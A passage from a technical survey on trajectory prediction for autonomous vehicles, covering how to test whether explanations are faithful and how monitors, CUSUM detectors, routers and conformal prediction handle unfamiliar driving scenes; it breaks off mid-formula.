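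## Checking whether an explanation is faithful

Careful choices of inputs, constraints and training data can lower a predictor's error in a new city, but they don't show what the trained network relies on. The network may receive a detailed map and still predict a right turn for every car that slows down. Whether an explanation of such a prediction is useful depends on who needs it.

An engineer needs to find the fault and fix it. According to *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), developers currently handle failures by retraining on new data, because the models are too opaque for them to find the root cause. An explanation such as "the model relies on speed and ignores the pedestrian crossing" would show the engineer which recordings to collect.

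A safety assessor has to judge whether the model will behave sensibly at junctions that nobody has tested, so the assessor needs to know in what share of scenes the explanation holds. A crash investigator asks a counterfactual question about a single scene, such as whether the model would have predicted that the car would go straight if the car had not slowed down. Answering that question requires the logged inputs and the exact version of the network that was running.

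A map of likely goals, like those in GNeVA's six example scenes, shows the investigator whether the model included the road straight ahead. Because the model computes its paths from those goals, the map is an accurate record of what it predicted, but it doesn't show why. Two networks could produce identical goal maps for the oncoming car, one because the car slowed down and the other because it moved into a right-turn lane. The engineer would have to fix the two networks differently, but couldn't tell them apart from the map.

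### Altering the named cause

An explanation implies that the prediction would have been different if the named cause had been different. Anyone who can run the model can test this:

1. State the explanation as a cause, such as "the model expects a right turn because the car slowed down".
2. Before running the model, write down how the output should change. Here, the probability of a right turn should fall by at least 30 percentage points if the car keeps its speed.
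3. Alter the named cause, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model.
4. Alter a randomly chosen input by a similar amount, and run the model again.
5. Repeat this in a few hundred scenes and compare the changes.

In this invented example, an engineer tests two rival explanations for the predicted right turns. The test includes a random input because almost any disturbance changes a network's output a little.

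| Alteration | Average fall in the probability of a right turn |
|---|---|
| The car keeps its speed | 58 points |
| The map no longer shows a right-turn lane | 6 points |
| A random input changes | 5 points |

The explanation based on speed passes the faithfulness check. The one based on the lane fails because removing the lane affects the prediction hardly more than altering a random input does, even though this explanation may sound more sensible.

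A failed test does not always mean that the network ignores the input. If the car has slowed down and also moved to the right, the network may treat either as a sufficient sign of a turn. Altering only one then has little effect on the prediction, so the engineer should also try altering both at once. The altered scene also has to be plausible. If the engineer changes the car's recorded speed but not its positions, the two contradict each other, and the prediction may change just because the input is strange. *Causal Agents* had a similar difficulty when it removed most of the traffic from city streets.

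Motzkus and colleagues note that they cannot benchmark their explanations thoroughly because nobody knows the correct ones. A developer can create a case where the correct explanation is known by planting a shortcut in the training data. For example, they could shift the tracks of all right-turning cars by ten centimetres, train a network on the altered data, and confirm that it relies on the shift. If an explanation method then fails to identify the shift, the developer should not trust it to find shortcuts that nobody planted.

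### Do predictors use other road users?

Input attribution methods divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) used one to test whether predictors use any information about other road users. Their method relies on Shapley values, a way of dividing a shared gain fairly among players in game theory. Here the players are the inputs, and the gain is the improvement in accuracy.

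For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / [n × C(n − 1, |S|)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. v(S) is the model's performance when it has only the inputs in S, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In effect, the formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the improvement from adding input i.

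Suppose a predictor has two inputs, the target vehicle's past track and a car merging in front of it. These final errors are invented.

| Inputs available | Final error |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 m |
| Merging car only | 9 m |
| Past track only | 4 m |
| Both | 2 m |

Adding the merging car reduces the error by 1 metre if it comes first and by 2 metres if it comes after the past track, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5 metres. Adding the past track reduces the error by 6 or 7 metres, so its value is 6.5 metres. The two values add up to 8 metres, the whole improvement from 10 metres to 2. A parked car that never affected the error would get a value of zero.

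A network needs all its inputs, so the researchers had to choose how to represent a missing one. They replaced the target's past track with that of a stationary road user, and removed neighbours by cutting their links to the target inside the network. They defined the social interaction score as the Shapley value of the most useful neighbour in each scene, averaged over all scenes. As a control, they added a random neighbour from another scene or time, which should contribute nothing.

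On two pedestrian and campus datasets and on nuScenes, the social interaction score was close to zero, and real neighbours contributed almost the same amount as random ones. The models did use neighbours on SportVU, a dataset of basketball games. Consistent with this, removing all the neighbours left Trajectron++'s final error on nuScenes unchanged at 0.77 but raised its error on SportVU by 69 percent, from 5.31 to 8.98.

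Makansi and colleagues conclude that the models can learn interactions but did not do so on the common benchmarks. This finding also weakens Tang and colleagues' suggestion that a discrete latent variable might stop a model from ignoring the traffic, because Trajectron++ has one. However, the nuScenes result is an average over all scenes, and the neighbours may have had no effect on the target in most of them. A model that used its neighbours correctly in one scene out of 200 would score close to zero too. The method measures the neighbours' effect on accuracy, so a neighbour that improves some predictions and worsens others can appear unused. Makansi and colleagues warn that a small value doesn't prove that the neighbours had no influence on the real driver.

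Later work suggests that newer predictors do react to traffic when it matters. When Jost and colleagues deleted the relevant vehicles, MTR's predictions changed considerably. This doesn't contradict the earlier Shapley finding, because they tested a different model and selected the vehicles most likely to matter. Motzkus and colleagues cite the Shapley finding as evidence that predictors make little use of the road layout, but that analysis covered only past tracks and neighbours.

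### Reading the features inside a network

Other methods examine a network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, looked for directions in them that correspond to ordinary descriptions of motion. They sorted recorded tracks into classes, such as low, moderate and high speed, and trained linear probes, very simple classifiers, to recover the class from the hidden state. For RedMotion, a transformer predictor trained on Waymo's data, the probe identified the speed class correctly in 94.5 percent of cases. This shows that the hidden state contains the speed, but the network may not use it to make its predictions.

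To test whether it does, they computed a control vector. They subtracted the hidden states of slow road users from those of fast ones and used principal component analysis to reduce the differences to their main direction, V. At prediction time they changed the hidden state to

hidden state + τ × V,

where τ sets the strength. The predicted speed rose and fell almost in proportion to τ, with a correlation of 0.988. In one example, raising the speed of a car about to turn right also changed its route, and the new route still followed the lanes.

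Altering the named feature has the expected effect, but the name may be too specific. The researchers also made vectors for acceleration and for the difference between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart, but these two were only 11.5 and 10.9 degrees from the speed vector. Adding the "vehicle" vector would therefore probably make the road user faster, much as the "speed" vector does. The main results also don't include a random direction of the same length for comparison, which would show how much of the effect is specific to V. The method worked less well when the researchers trained RedMotion on Argoverse 2 with tracks of the same length as Waymo's, with the correlation falling to 0.877.

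A control vector requires someone to choose the feature beforehand. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. Networks tend to store more features than they have numbers in a hidden state, so each number takes part in several of them. The autoencoder rewrites the hidden state x as a list of features z, usually a longer one, in which only a few entries differ from zero, and then tries to reconstruct x:

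z = ReLU(W_enc × x)

x̂ = W_dec × z

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W_enc and W_dec are tables of trained weights. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ |z_i|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. If λ is 0.1, a reconstruction error of 0.2 with activations that add up to 5 gives a loss of 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.7. A reconstruction error of 0.5 with a single activation of 1 gives a lower loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6, so training pushes towards the second result. Many versions keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero, with or without this penalty.

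Motzkus and colleagues applied this method to a small version of Wayformer. Their autoencoder had 49,152 features, of which about 27,000 were ever active. To name a feature, they looked at the scenes that activated it most. One feature was active mainly in left turns, and when they increased it in randomly chosen scenes, the predictions shifted left. They also made the kind of comparison the procedure calls for, and found that changing this feature altered the predictions much more than changing the other features they tested.

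Other features were harder to name, and one seemed to respond to a single scene. Even the "left turn" feature has the same limitation as a goal map. It shows that the network predicts a left turn, but not which inputs activated the feature.

### Two studies of planners

Two studies from 2026 test sparse autoencoders more thoroughly, but both examine the ego vehicle's planner rather than predictions of other vehicles' motion. Their methods could carry over to a predictor, but their results don't show how well predictions can be explained.

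Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied GTRS, a planner that gives each candidate path separate scores for matters such as collisions, traffic lights and progress. They trained an autoencoder with 256 features on the hidden state just before the scoring, and measured how strongly each feature affected each score. Features that detect a car close ahead also affected the traffic-light score. They attribute this to a correlation in the data, since a car close ahead often means a junction or traffic light is nearby. An engineer would want to know about this shortcut because it could fail in ordinary queues.

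They then suppressed a feature that had a negative influence on several scores, along with two others closely correlated with it. The table shows the effect on NAVSIM, an open-loop planning benchmark where higher scores are better.

| Score | All features active | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the correct direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
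| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Without an autoencoder, the planner's overall score was 0.524, so the edited version was better than the original. The edited version also drove more cautiously and made less progress.

This is a striking gain from switching off three features, but it is weaker as evidence for the explanation. The paper does not say in words what the three features represent, so the intervention fixed a problem without explaining it. The paper also doesn't report the effect of suppressing three random features. That comparison matters because one of the larger autoencoders raised the overall score to 0.552 with nothing suppressed, so some changes to the hidden state apparently improve this planner even if nobody understands why.

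Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) include more controls in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. Their planner receives a front camera image, the vehicle's recent motion and the intended route (left, straight or right), and chooses among 50 candidate paths. They trained an autoencoder with 384 features on the planner's hidden state and grouped the features that tend to be active together. The most active group indicated the intended route in 98.3 percent of scenes. This result is less impressive because the planner receives the route as an input.

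In a more demanding test, the researchers used an image editor to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, while keeping the other inputs the same. They recorded which features responded to each edit. Separately, they increased each of these features by hand and measured how much harder the planner braked. If a feature really represents a reason to stop, it should become more active after the edit, and increasing it should cause braking.

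The two effects had the same direction in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features respond to the image without clearly affecting braking. An engineer who named a feature "red light" after looking at the images would often be wrong about what it does.

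They also used the features to correct the planner's scores, which reduced its average error by 3.44 percent. A correction based on the original hidden state achieved 80 percent of that improvement, and one based on an encoder that started untrained and learned during the task reduced the error by 2.86 percent. The planner's average error was 1.40 metres, so the sparse features reduced it by about a centimetre more than either alternative. All these tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether the vehicle would have driven better.

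### Interpretable by design or explained afterwards

Some researchers prefer to avoid these uncertain readings by building models whose intermediate quantities have a meaning from the start. The main argument for such models is that the explanation is part of the calculation. In the Descriptive Variational Autoencoder, for example, a car cannot change lanes unless the variable for sideways movement changes, so nobody has to check whether that variable affects the prediction. The answers in GRIT's decision trees also determine the score directly. *Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction* (Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand, 2024) also covers networks with built-in kinematic models, similar to the motion model in Trajectron++.

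The measured losses in accuracy from using such models are mostly small, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. Taş and Wagner write that accuracy and interpretability often conflict, because the more accurate methods tend to be more complex. *TPK* (2025) adds kinematic models for every type of road user to HPTR and reports a slight loss of accuracy on Argoverse 2, but the model no longer predicts physically impossible paths. The Descriptive Variational Autoencoder also lost little accuracy, although OGRIT did worse than a recurrent network.

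Explaining a model after training can also change its output. Inserting the autoencoder into GTRS lowered its overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, even with no features suppressed. In Wayformer, the autoencoder moved the most probable path by 26 centimetres on average. If the vehicle drives without the autoencoder, the explanation describes a slightly different model from the one in use. Control vectors and Shapley values avoid this problem because they leave the original network in place.

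A stronger argument for explaining models after training is that designers can only build in concepts they have thought of. Nobody would have designed a planner in which a car close ahead affects the traffic-light score, and the engineers needed a tool that examines the trained network to discover this effect. Developers can also apply such tools to the accurate models they already use.

The label "interpretable by design" also applies only to the part of a model that was designed to be interpretable. GNeVA's goals are easy to read, but a neural network still produces them. *TPK* uses a rule to estimate how important each neighbour is and trains the network's interaction layer to follow it. The resulting weights will look sensible because they were trained to match a sensible rule, but later layers could still rely on something else. *TPK* does report that wrong predictions tend to occur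 where the weights depart from the rule, which suggests that the weights carry some useful information. Comparing the effect of deleting the neighbour with the highest weight with that of deleting a random one would test whether the prediction depends on the weights.

A kinematic model at the output seems worth including in most predictors because its drawbacks are small. It makes the predicted paths easier to check but doesn't explain why the predictor forecasts a turn, so an engineer still has to test how the inputs affect the prediction. Deleting or altering inputs currently shows this more clearly than examining features inside the network.

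### Explanations in unfamiliar places

Explanations are most needed where the predictor is least reliable, but researchers have rarely studied them there. Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, are an exception. They trained VectorNet, a predictor that represents tracks and lanes as chains of arrows, on one INTERACTION location at a time and tested it on the others. They then used integrated gradients to explain the errors. This method gradually changes each input from an uninformative baseline x′ to its real value x and averages how sensitive the accuracy is along the way:

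attribution of input i = (x_i − x′_i) × average gradient with respect to input i

The study compared a model trained on data from a Chinese motorway with one trained on data from an American roundabout, testing both at the same American intersection, which was in neither model's training data.

| | Trained on motorway | Trained on roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at the intersection | 89% | 53% |
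| Attribution to the target's own track | 68% | 58% |
| Attribution to other road users | 28% | 26% |
| Attribution to the map | 4% | 16% |

The motorway model hardly used the map, which is a plausible reason for its poor result. But it also differs from the roundabout model in many other ways. A direct test would be to alter the map and check whether the roundabout model's predictions change more than the motorway model's.

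Individual scenes show why a high attribution can mislead. In one, a motorway model gave high attributions to the stop lines and other markings at an intersection, but its training data contained no such markings and it could not use them correctly. In another, a model relied almost entirely on the target's past track and missed a left turn inside a roundabout. Lu and colleagues accept that their method shows which inputs receive weight but not how the model uses them. Their method and the Shapley analysis both need the recorded future to measure accuracy, so neither can explain a prediction while the vehicle is driving.

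Taş and Wagner tested their control vectors on an artificial shift. They halved the speeds in the future part of Waymo's recordings and left the past unchanged, which raised RedMotion's average error to 3.27 metres. Applying the speed vector with τ = −50 reduced the error to 1.17 metres. This shows that the vector still works as a control, but the researchers knew the size of the shift and chose τ to match. In a new city, a developer would first have to discover that drivers were slower.

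None of these studies measures whether explanations become less faithful in unfamiliar places. Those from sparse autoencoders probably do, because the autoencoders learn their features from familiar scenes and people name those features by looking at familiar examples. A feature called "left turn" might respond to something else at a junction with an unusual shape. A developer can start by comparing the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the training city and the new one, since a large increase means that its features no longer describe the hidden state well. The developer can then run the five-step procedure in both cities. If altering the car's speed has the expected effect in 90 percent of scenes in the training city but only 60 percent in the new one, the assessor cannot rely on that explanation in the new city.

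## Recognising unfamiliar scenes on the road

A developer can test a predictor and its explanations in a new city before sending vehicles there, but no test covers every junction and every kind of driver. So the vehicle also needs a monitor, a program that runs alongside the predictor and raises an alarm when the forecasts seem unreliable.

### What a monitor can measure

Many monitors compare each camera image with the training images and flag fog, snow or strange objects. But a prediction can fail when none of these is present. In the city with raised crossings, the perception software may track every car correctly in bright sunshine while the predictor forecasts a right turn for each car that slows down. These monitors can also raise unnecessary alarms. Fresh snow looks unusual, but traffic on a straight road may keep moving much as predicted.

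In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) argue for monitoring the predicted paths, because the planner acts on those rather than on images. In their recordings, prediction errors could rise sharply without any noticeable change in the number of road users, their speeds or the local map.

A monitor of predictions can use several signals:

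- **Disagreement.** The monitor measures how much the forecasts of several networks differ, as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The signal is available immediately, but running several networks takes computing power.
- **Density of internal features.** A developer fits a probability distribution to the hidden states that familiar scenes produce, and the monitor flags any scene whose hidden state is improbable. This needs only one network.
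- **Recent errors.** The monitor waits to see where each vehicle went and compares that with the forecast. This measures the failure directly, but only afterwards.

A developer can also train a classifier to recognise scenes where the predictor tends to make large errors. Wang and colleagues describe a comparison in which this simple method did better than disagreement and two other approaches. They warn that the classifier works only if the failures in its training data resemble the ones the vehicle will meet, which is hard to ensure.

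### Disagreement between models

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) presented an influential early system for driving. Earlier researchers had used several networks to detect and avoid dangerous actions in navigation. Filos and colleagues also used disagreement between the networks to choose a safer plan and to decide when to ask for help. Their networks plan the ego vehicle's path instead of predicting how other vehicles will move.

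One method trains several networks, each on a different random sample of human or expert driving. Each network gives a candidate plan a log-likelihood, which is high if an expert would probably drive that way. The variance of these values across the networks measures epistemic uncertainty. For example, if the ego vehicle reaches an unfamiliar roundabout, the networks may give the same plan very different log-likelihoods, and this high variance suggests that the scene is unlike the training data.

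| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter now | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2.7 | −6 | 5.6 |
| Wait | −3 | −3 | −4 | −3.3 | −4 | 0.2 |

Choosing the plan with the best average score would send the vehicle into the roundabout, while choosing the one with the best worst-case score makes it wait, because one network assigns a very low probability to an expert entering. Filos and colleagues tested both rules.

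The planner was trained in one simulated town and tested on roundabouts, hills and unusual turns that the town did not have. At roundabouts, the worst-case rule completed only 42 percent of drives without an infraction, compared with 38 percent for the averaging rule and 20 percent for a comparable planner with a single network. On hills, the figures were 88, 98 and 70 percent, respectively. High variance also gave a useful warning four seconds before crashes, whereas the single network's likelihood did not.

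For such cases, Filos and colleagues propose an adaptive version of their planner, which hands control to an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold, records what the expert does and updates the networks. Success rates rose as the planner collected more demonstrations, but they acknowledge that it needs many demonstrations and may forget what it learned earlier. In their experiments the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which was always available, whereas a vehicle without a driver would need another source of help.

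Disagreement between networks has been less useful for predicting other vehicles. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) reports results on Shifts, a dataset recorded in Russia, Israel and the United States whose test set adds unfamiliar cities and weather. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would give 50 percent. Two detectors based on the approach of Filos and colleagues scored between 51 and 53 percent, and using five networks instead of one did not help. This may be because networks trained on the same recordings learn the same shortcuts.

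### Adding up the evidence from small errors

A monitor that tracks recent errors has to distinguish a lasting change from one unusual driver. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, does this by adding up evidence over time.

Let f(e) be the probability density of a prediction error e in familiar conditions, and g(e) its density after a change. Each new error e_t provides the evidence

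ℓ_t = ln [g(e_t) / f(e_t)].

This is positive if the error is more typical of changed conditions and negative if it is more typical of familiar ones. If the change happened at step j, the total evidence for it at step t is ℓ_j + … + ℓ_t. Nobody knows j, so the method uses whichever starting point gives the largest total, or zero if every total is negative. Call the result S_t. The best total ending at step t is ℓ_t plus the best total ending one step earlier, which gives a simple rule:

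S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ℓ_t), starting from S_0 = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold b. It stores only one number, however long the vehicle has been driving.

Suppose errors average 1 metre in familiar conditions and 2 metres after a change, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The evidence then simplifies to ℓ_t = 4e_t − 6, so an error of 1.5 metres is equally likely before and after the change. In this invented drive, conditions change at step 4.

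| Step | Error (metres) | Evidence ℓ | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

A threshold of 1.5 causes a false alarm at step 2. A threshold of 3 avoids it and detects the change at step 5, while a threshold of 5 delays the alarm until step 6. Checking each error separately would not work here, because the harmless error at step 2 is larger than the first error after the change.

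If the errors are independent and f is correct, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b steps, where e is the number 2.718. After a change, the sum in this example grows by about 2 per step, so detection takes roughly b/2 steps. At ten steps per second, eight hours of driving has 288,000 steps. Allowing one false alarm in that time requires a threshold b of about 12.6, which gives a delay of about six steps, or 0.6 seconds. In theory, then, raising the threshold reduces false alarms while adding little delay.

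In practice, the errors are not independent, because three-second forecasts made a tenth of a second apart cover almost the same future. One driver who brakes unexpectedly can therefore cause a long run of large errors, so developers should set the threshold using recordings of whole drives. These recordings should show familiar scenes but be kept out of the predictor's training data. Errors on training data are usually too small, and a threshold based on them would make ordinary driving look unfamiliar.

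### When normal errors come in two groups

The calculation above assumes a single distribution of normal errors. Guo and Su found that the errors of two predictors, GRIP++ and FQA, fell into a low group and a high group on each of three datasets. The high group contained 6 percent of the errors for GRIP++ on American motorways and 42 percent for FQA on city traffic in Beijing. Steady motorway traffic is easy to predict, but large errors occasionally occur when someone merges or changes lane. Road users interact constantly at busy urban junctions, and the errors switch between the groups much more often.

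A detector with one distribution for both groups may raise a false alarm after several large but normal errors at a busy junction. On a quiet motorway, it may miss a rise in error that is unusual there but small compared with errors in the city. Guo and Su's Mode-Aware CUSUM keeps a separate sum and threshold for each group. ("Mode" here means a group of errors, not one of a driver's possible futures.) For each new error, it does the following:

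1. It assigns the error to the low or high group, whichever makes the error more probable once the size of the group is taken into account.
2. It computes the evidence ℓ using that group's own density in place of f.
3. It adds the evidence to that group's sum and updates that group's threshold.
4. It raises an alarm if the sum has reached the threshold.

For group m, the threshold is calculated from

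h_m = 2 / (r_m × σ_m)² × ln [(1 − β) / α],

where σ_m is the standard deviation of the last 50 errors in the group, α and β are the target rates of false alarms and missed changes, and r_m is a setting (0.5 for the low group and 0.3 for the high one). The threshold moves a tenth of the way towards h_m at each update, so that it doesn't jump about.

If α and β are both 0.05 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, h is 23.6 for the low group and 16.4 for the high group. The noisier group has the lower threshold, but its wider density already makes large errors count as weaker evidence. The formula itself is harder to justify, because in the classical test that Guo and Su cite, the logarithm alone is the threshold for the summed evidence. Dividing it by the average evidence per step gives the expected number of steps to a decision. The formula is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb that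 r_m has to correct.

Guo and Su simulated four patterns of switching between the groups and compared this detector with a CUSUM that uses one distribution. The times between false alarms are converted from the paper's logarithms.

| Switching between groups | Delay, one distribution (steps) | Delay, mode-aware (steps) | Steps between false alarms, one distribution | Steps between false alarms, mode-aware |
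|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 11.8 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Depends on the previous group | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Arbitrary | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| Random at every step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

The delay fell by 40 percent in the second row and 30 percent in the third, which Guo and Su consider closest to real driving. It fell by 4 percent without switching. For random switching, the paper reports a fall of 14.6 percent, but the delays it lists work out to a fall of 6.5 percent.

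The false-alarm rates are far too high for a vehicle that brakes at every alarm. At ten steps per second, even the mode-aware detector would raise a false alarm every four to five minutes. In another experiment, its false-alarm rate was about 0.035, which by the paper's definition means one every 29 steps, or about every three seconds. The delay in that experiment was 8.2 steps if the detector was given the distribution of errors after the change, and 12.4 steps if it was not. Most of the main results use the first, more favourable assumption. The changes were also artificial. The researchers shifted the observed tracks slightly, within physical limits, to cause large prediction errors, so the delays might be different in a new city.

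A follow-up, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), introduced a detector that uses pairs of consecutive errors. If a junction produces the usual proportions of low and high errors but switches between them much more often, the change shows up in the pairs even though each error looks normal by itself. The detector measures how far the distribution of recent pairs is from a reference and adds up the excess, as CUSUM does. At matched false-alarm rates, its delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for the mode-aware detector and 36.2 for the version with one distribution.

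The new detector's reported delay is puzzling. In the paper's algorithm, the detector divides the errors into separate blocks of 50 and can raise an alarm only at the end of a block, so a change at a random moment should take about 25 steps on average to detect, even if the first check succeeds. A footnote mentions a sliding window, which would allow earlier alarms. The task also remains difficult. When set to catch 95 percent of the altered cases, the new detector wrongly flagged 24 percent of the normal ones on motorways and 39 percent in Beijing.

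### Forecasting the past

De Vita and colleagues wanted a signal that does not depend on the future. Their method tests whether a network can forecast a part of the track that the vehicle has already observed:

1. Take a trained predictor and freeze its encoder, the part that summarises the scene.
2. Split each observed track into two halves. For Shifts, with five seconds of history, each half lasts about 2.5 seconds.
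3. Stretch the first half to the length the encoder expects, and train a new decoder to forecast the second half from the encoder's output.
4. On the road, run this decoder and compute its loss, −log p(second half | first half, scene).
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers entering the decoder's last layer. The length of this gradient is the score, and a high value should mean an unfamiliar scene.

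The gradient measures how much the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly. A simplified case suggests why it may be more informative than the loss. Suppose the decoder predicts one position with a bell curve of standard deviation σ and is wrong by distance d. Ignoring a constant, the loss is d²/(2σ²) + ln σ, and its gradient with respect to the predicted position has size d/σ².

| Forecast | σ | d | Loss | Gradient |
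|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 1 m | 2 m | 2.0 | 2 |
| Overconfident | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 2.2 | 30 |

The losses are similar, but the gradient is 15 times as large for the overconfident forecast. The real score also depends on the last layer's weights, so this comparison gives only an intuition.

On Shifts, the gradient achieved an AUROC of 71 percent, compared with 51 percent for the loss from the same decoder and 57 percent for the best existing method in the comparison, which uses the density of internal features. The improvement is large, but the gradient would still wrongly rank a familiar scene above an unfamiliar one in 29 percent of pairs.

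De Vita and colleagues also removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the Argoverse training data and tried to detect them in testing. Their method's AUROC was 71, 70 and 79 percent respectively, compared with 61, 55 and 71 percent for the best of three standard detectors. But the unfamiliar tracks often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, while the method relies on them having larger gradients. The researchers suggest that training had not converged properly, but they do not explain how this fits with the high AUROC. A developer using the method in a new city would not know in advance whether high or low scores indicated an unfamiliar scene.

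Results were better in a simple driving simulator, where the method monitored a planner and had to identify collisions one second before impact. It achieved 96 percent at both intersections and roundabouts, compared with 68 and 91 percent for the best alternative. Because the collisions involved a simulated planner, these results are poor evidence about forecasts for human drivers. The method's score can be computed in three to four milliseconds as soon as the track is available, but it cannot reflect unfamiliar behaviour that begins after the observed track ends.

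### Switching to a simpler predictor

One way to respond to an unfamiliar scene is to replace the neural network's forecast with a simpler one. In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) combine MTR with a constant-velocity model and train a second network, the router, to choose between them.

The router takes in the scene and one candidate forecast and outputs a score R. For each training scene, the recorded path shows which of the two forecasts was more accurate, and training minimises

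−ln σ(R_better − R_worse),

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). If the better forecast scores 2 and the worse one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the wrong way round, it is 1.31. (The paper calls σ a ReLU, but that would make the loss infinite for every wrong ranking, so this is probably a slip.) The router trains at the same time as MTR and therefore learns from MTR's poor early forecasts as well as its good later ones. On the road, the system uses whichever forecast has the higher score.

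Li and colleagues tested it from Waymo to Argoverse and from Argoverse to Waymo. The table gives the average error in metres, using the best of six paths where the predictor outputs several.

| Predictor | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Router based on disagreement of three MTRs | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Learned router | 3.05 | 4.41 |
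| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The learned router reduced MTR's error by 56 percent in one direction and 12 percent in the other. But on Argoverse, constant velocity alone would have achieved most of the gain, and the router improved on constant velocity by only 7 percent. The router based on disagreement did worse than using the better of the two predictors throughout, which again suggests that disagreement is a weak signal for this task. When all the test data was familiar, switching made the forecasts slightly worse.

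MTR's errors in this experiment are suspiciously large. After training on Waymo, its final error was 12.9 metres on Argoverse, whereas in Messaoud's experiments an MTR trained on Waymo had a final error of 2.5 metres on nuScenes. The test datasets differ, but differences in how the researchers converted the data might also explain part of the gap. If so, the router was partly compensating for a problem that better conversion would remove.

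A router can only choose between the forecasts it receives, and both may be wrong. Constant velocity is also not always the cautious choice. If it predicts that an oncoming car will go straight, the ego vehicle waits, which is safe, but if it predicts that a car starting to merge will stay in its lane, the ego vehicle may not leave enough room.

Wang and colleagues describe two alternatives to this kind of switching. RuleFuser combines evidence from a learned model and a rule-based planner, giving the rules more weight when the learned model has little evidence. Another system keeps a second copy of the predictor, updates it during the drive, and switches to it if it has been more accurate than the original for some time.

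### Regions with a coverage guarantee

The vehicle can keep the forecast but leave more room around the predicted position. Conformal prediction calculates how much room is needed to cover the true position with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. It works with any predictor and does not require the predictor's own probabilities to be accurate.

The simplest version needs n recorded cases that the predictor did not train on. For each one, the developer measures the distance between the predicted and actual position, say three seconds ahead. For a target of 1 − α, the developer sorts these errors and takes the k-th smallest, where

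k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 cases and a target of 90 percent, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is two metres, the vehicle draws a circle with a two-metre radius around each new prediction. If the predictor outputs six paths, the developer can measure the error as the distance to the nearest path and draw one circle for each path.

If the new case comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 20, so the chance that it ranks 18th or lower is 18/20, or 90 percent. Formally, the proof requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability.

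The guarantee is an average over cases. If nine tenths of vehicles go straight and the rest turn, circles that contain 95 percent of the vehicles going straight but only 45 percent of those turning still contain 90 percent overall. Developers can reduce this problem by computing separate radii for straight roads and junctions, as long as they have enough recordings of each.

A new city breaks exchangeability. If every error there is 50 percent larger, the two-metre circle contains only the cases that would have had an error below 1.33 metres in the old city, and the 90 percent guarantee no longer holds. There are several ways to repair it:

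- **Local recalibration.** The developer collects new cases in the city and recomputes the radius. This restores the guarantee without retraining the predictor, but not for the period before the data is available.
- **Weighting.** The developer gives more weight to old cases that resemble scenes in the new city. This works if the mix of scenes has changed but drivers behave the same way in each kind of scene. It fails when drivers react differently to a scene that looks the same to the predictor.
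- **A safety margin.** The developer chooses a limit on how much the error distribution might change and enlarges the region to cover the worst case within it. The guarantee then depends on that limit, which is hard to know in advance.
- **Online adjustment.** The vehicle changes the radius according to whether recent regions contained the true position.

Adaptive conformal inference is the best-known form of online adjustment. Let α be the target miss rate and α_t the level used to compute the current radius. After each result, the vehicle sets

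α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t),

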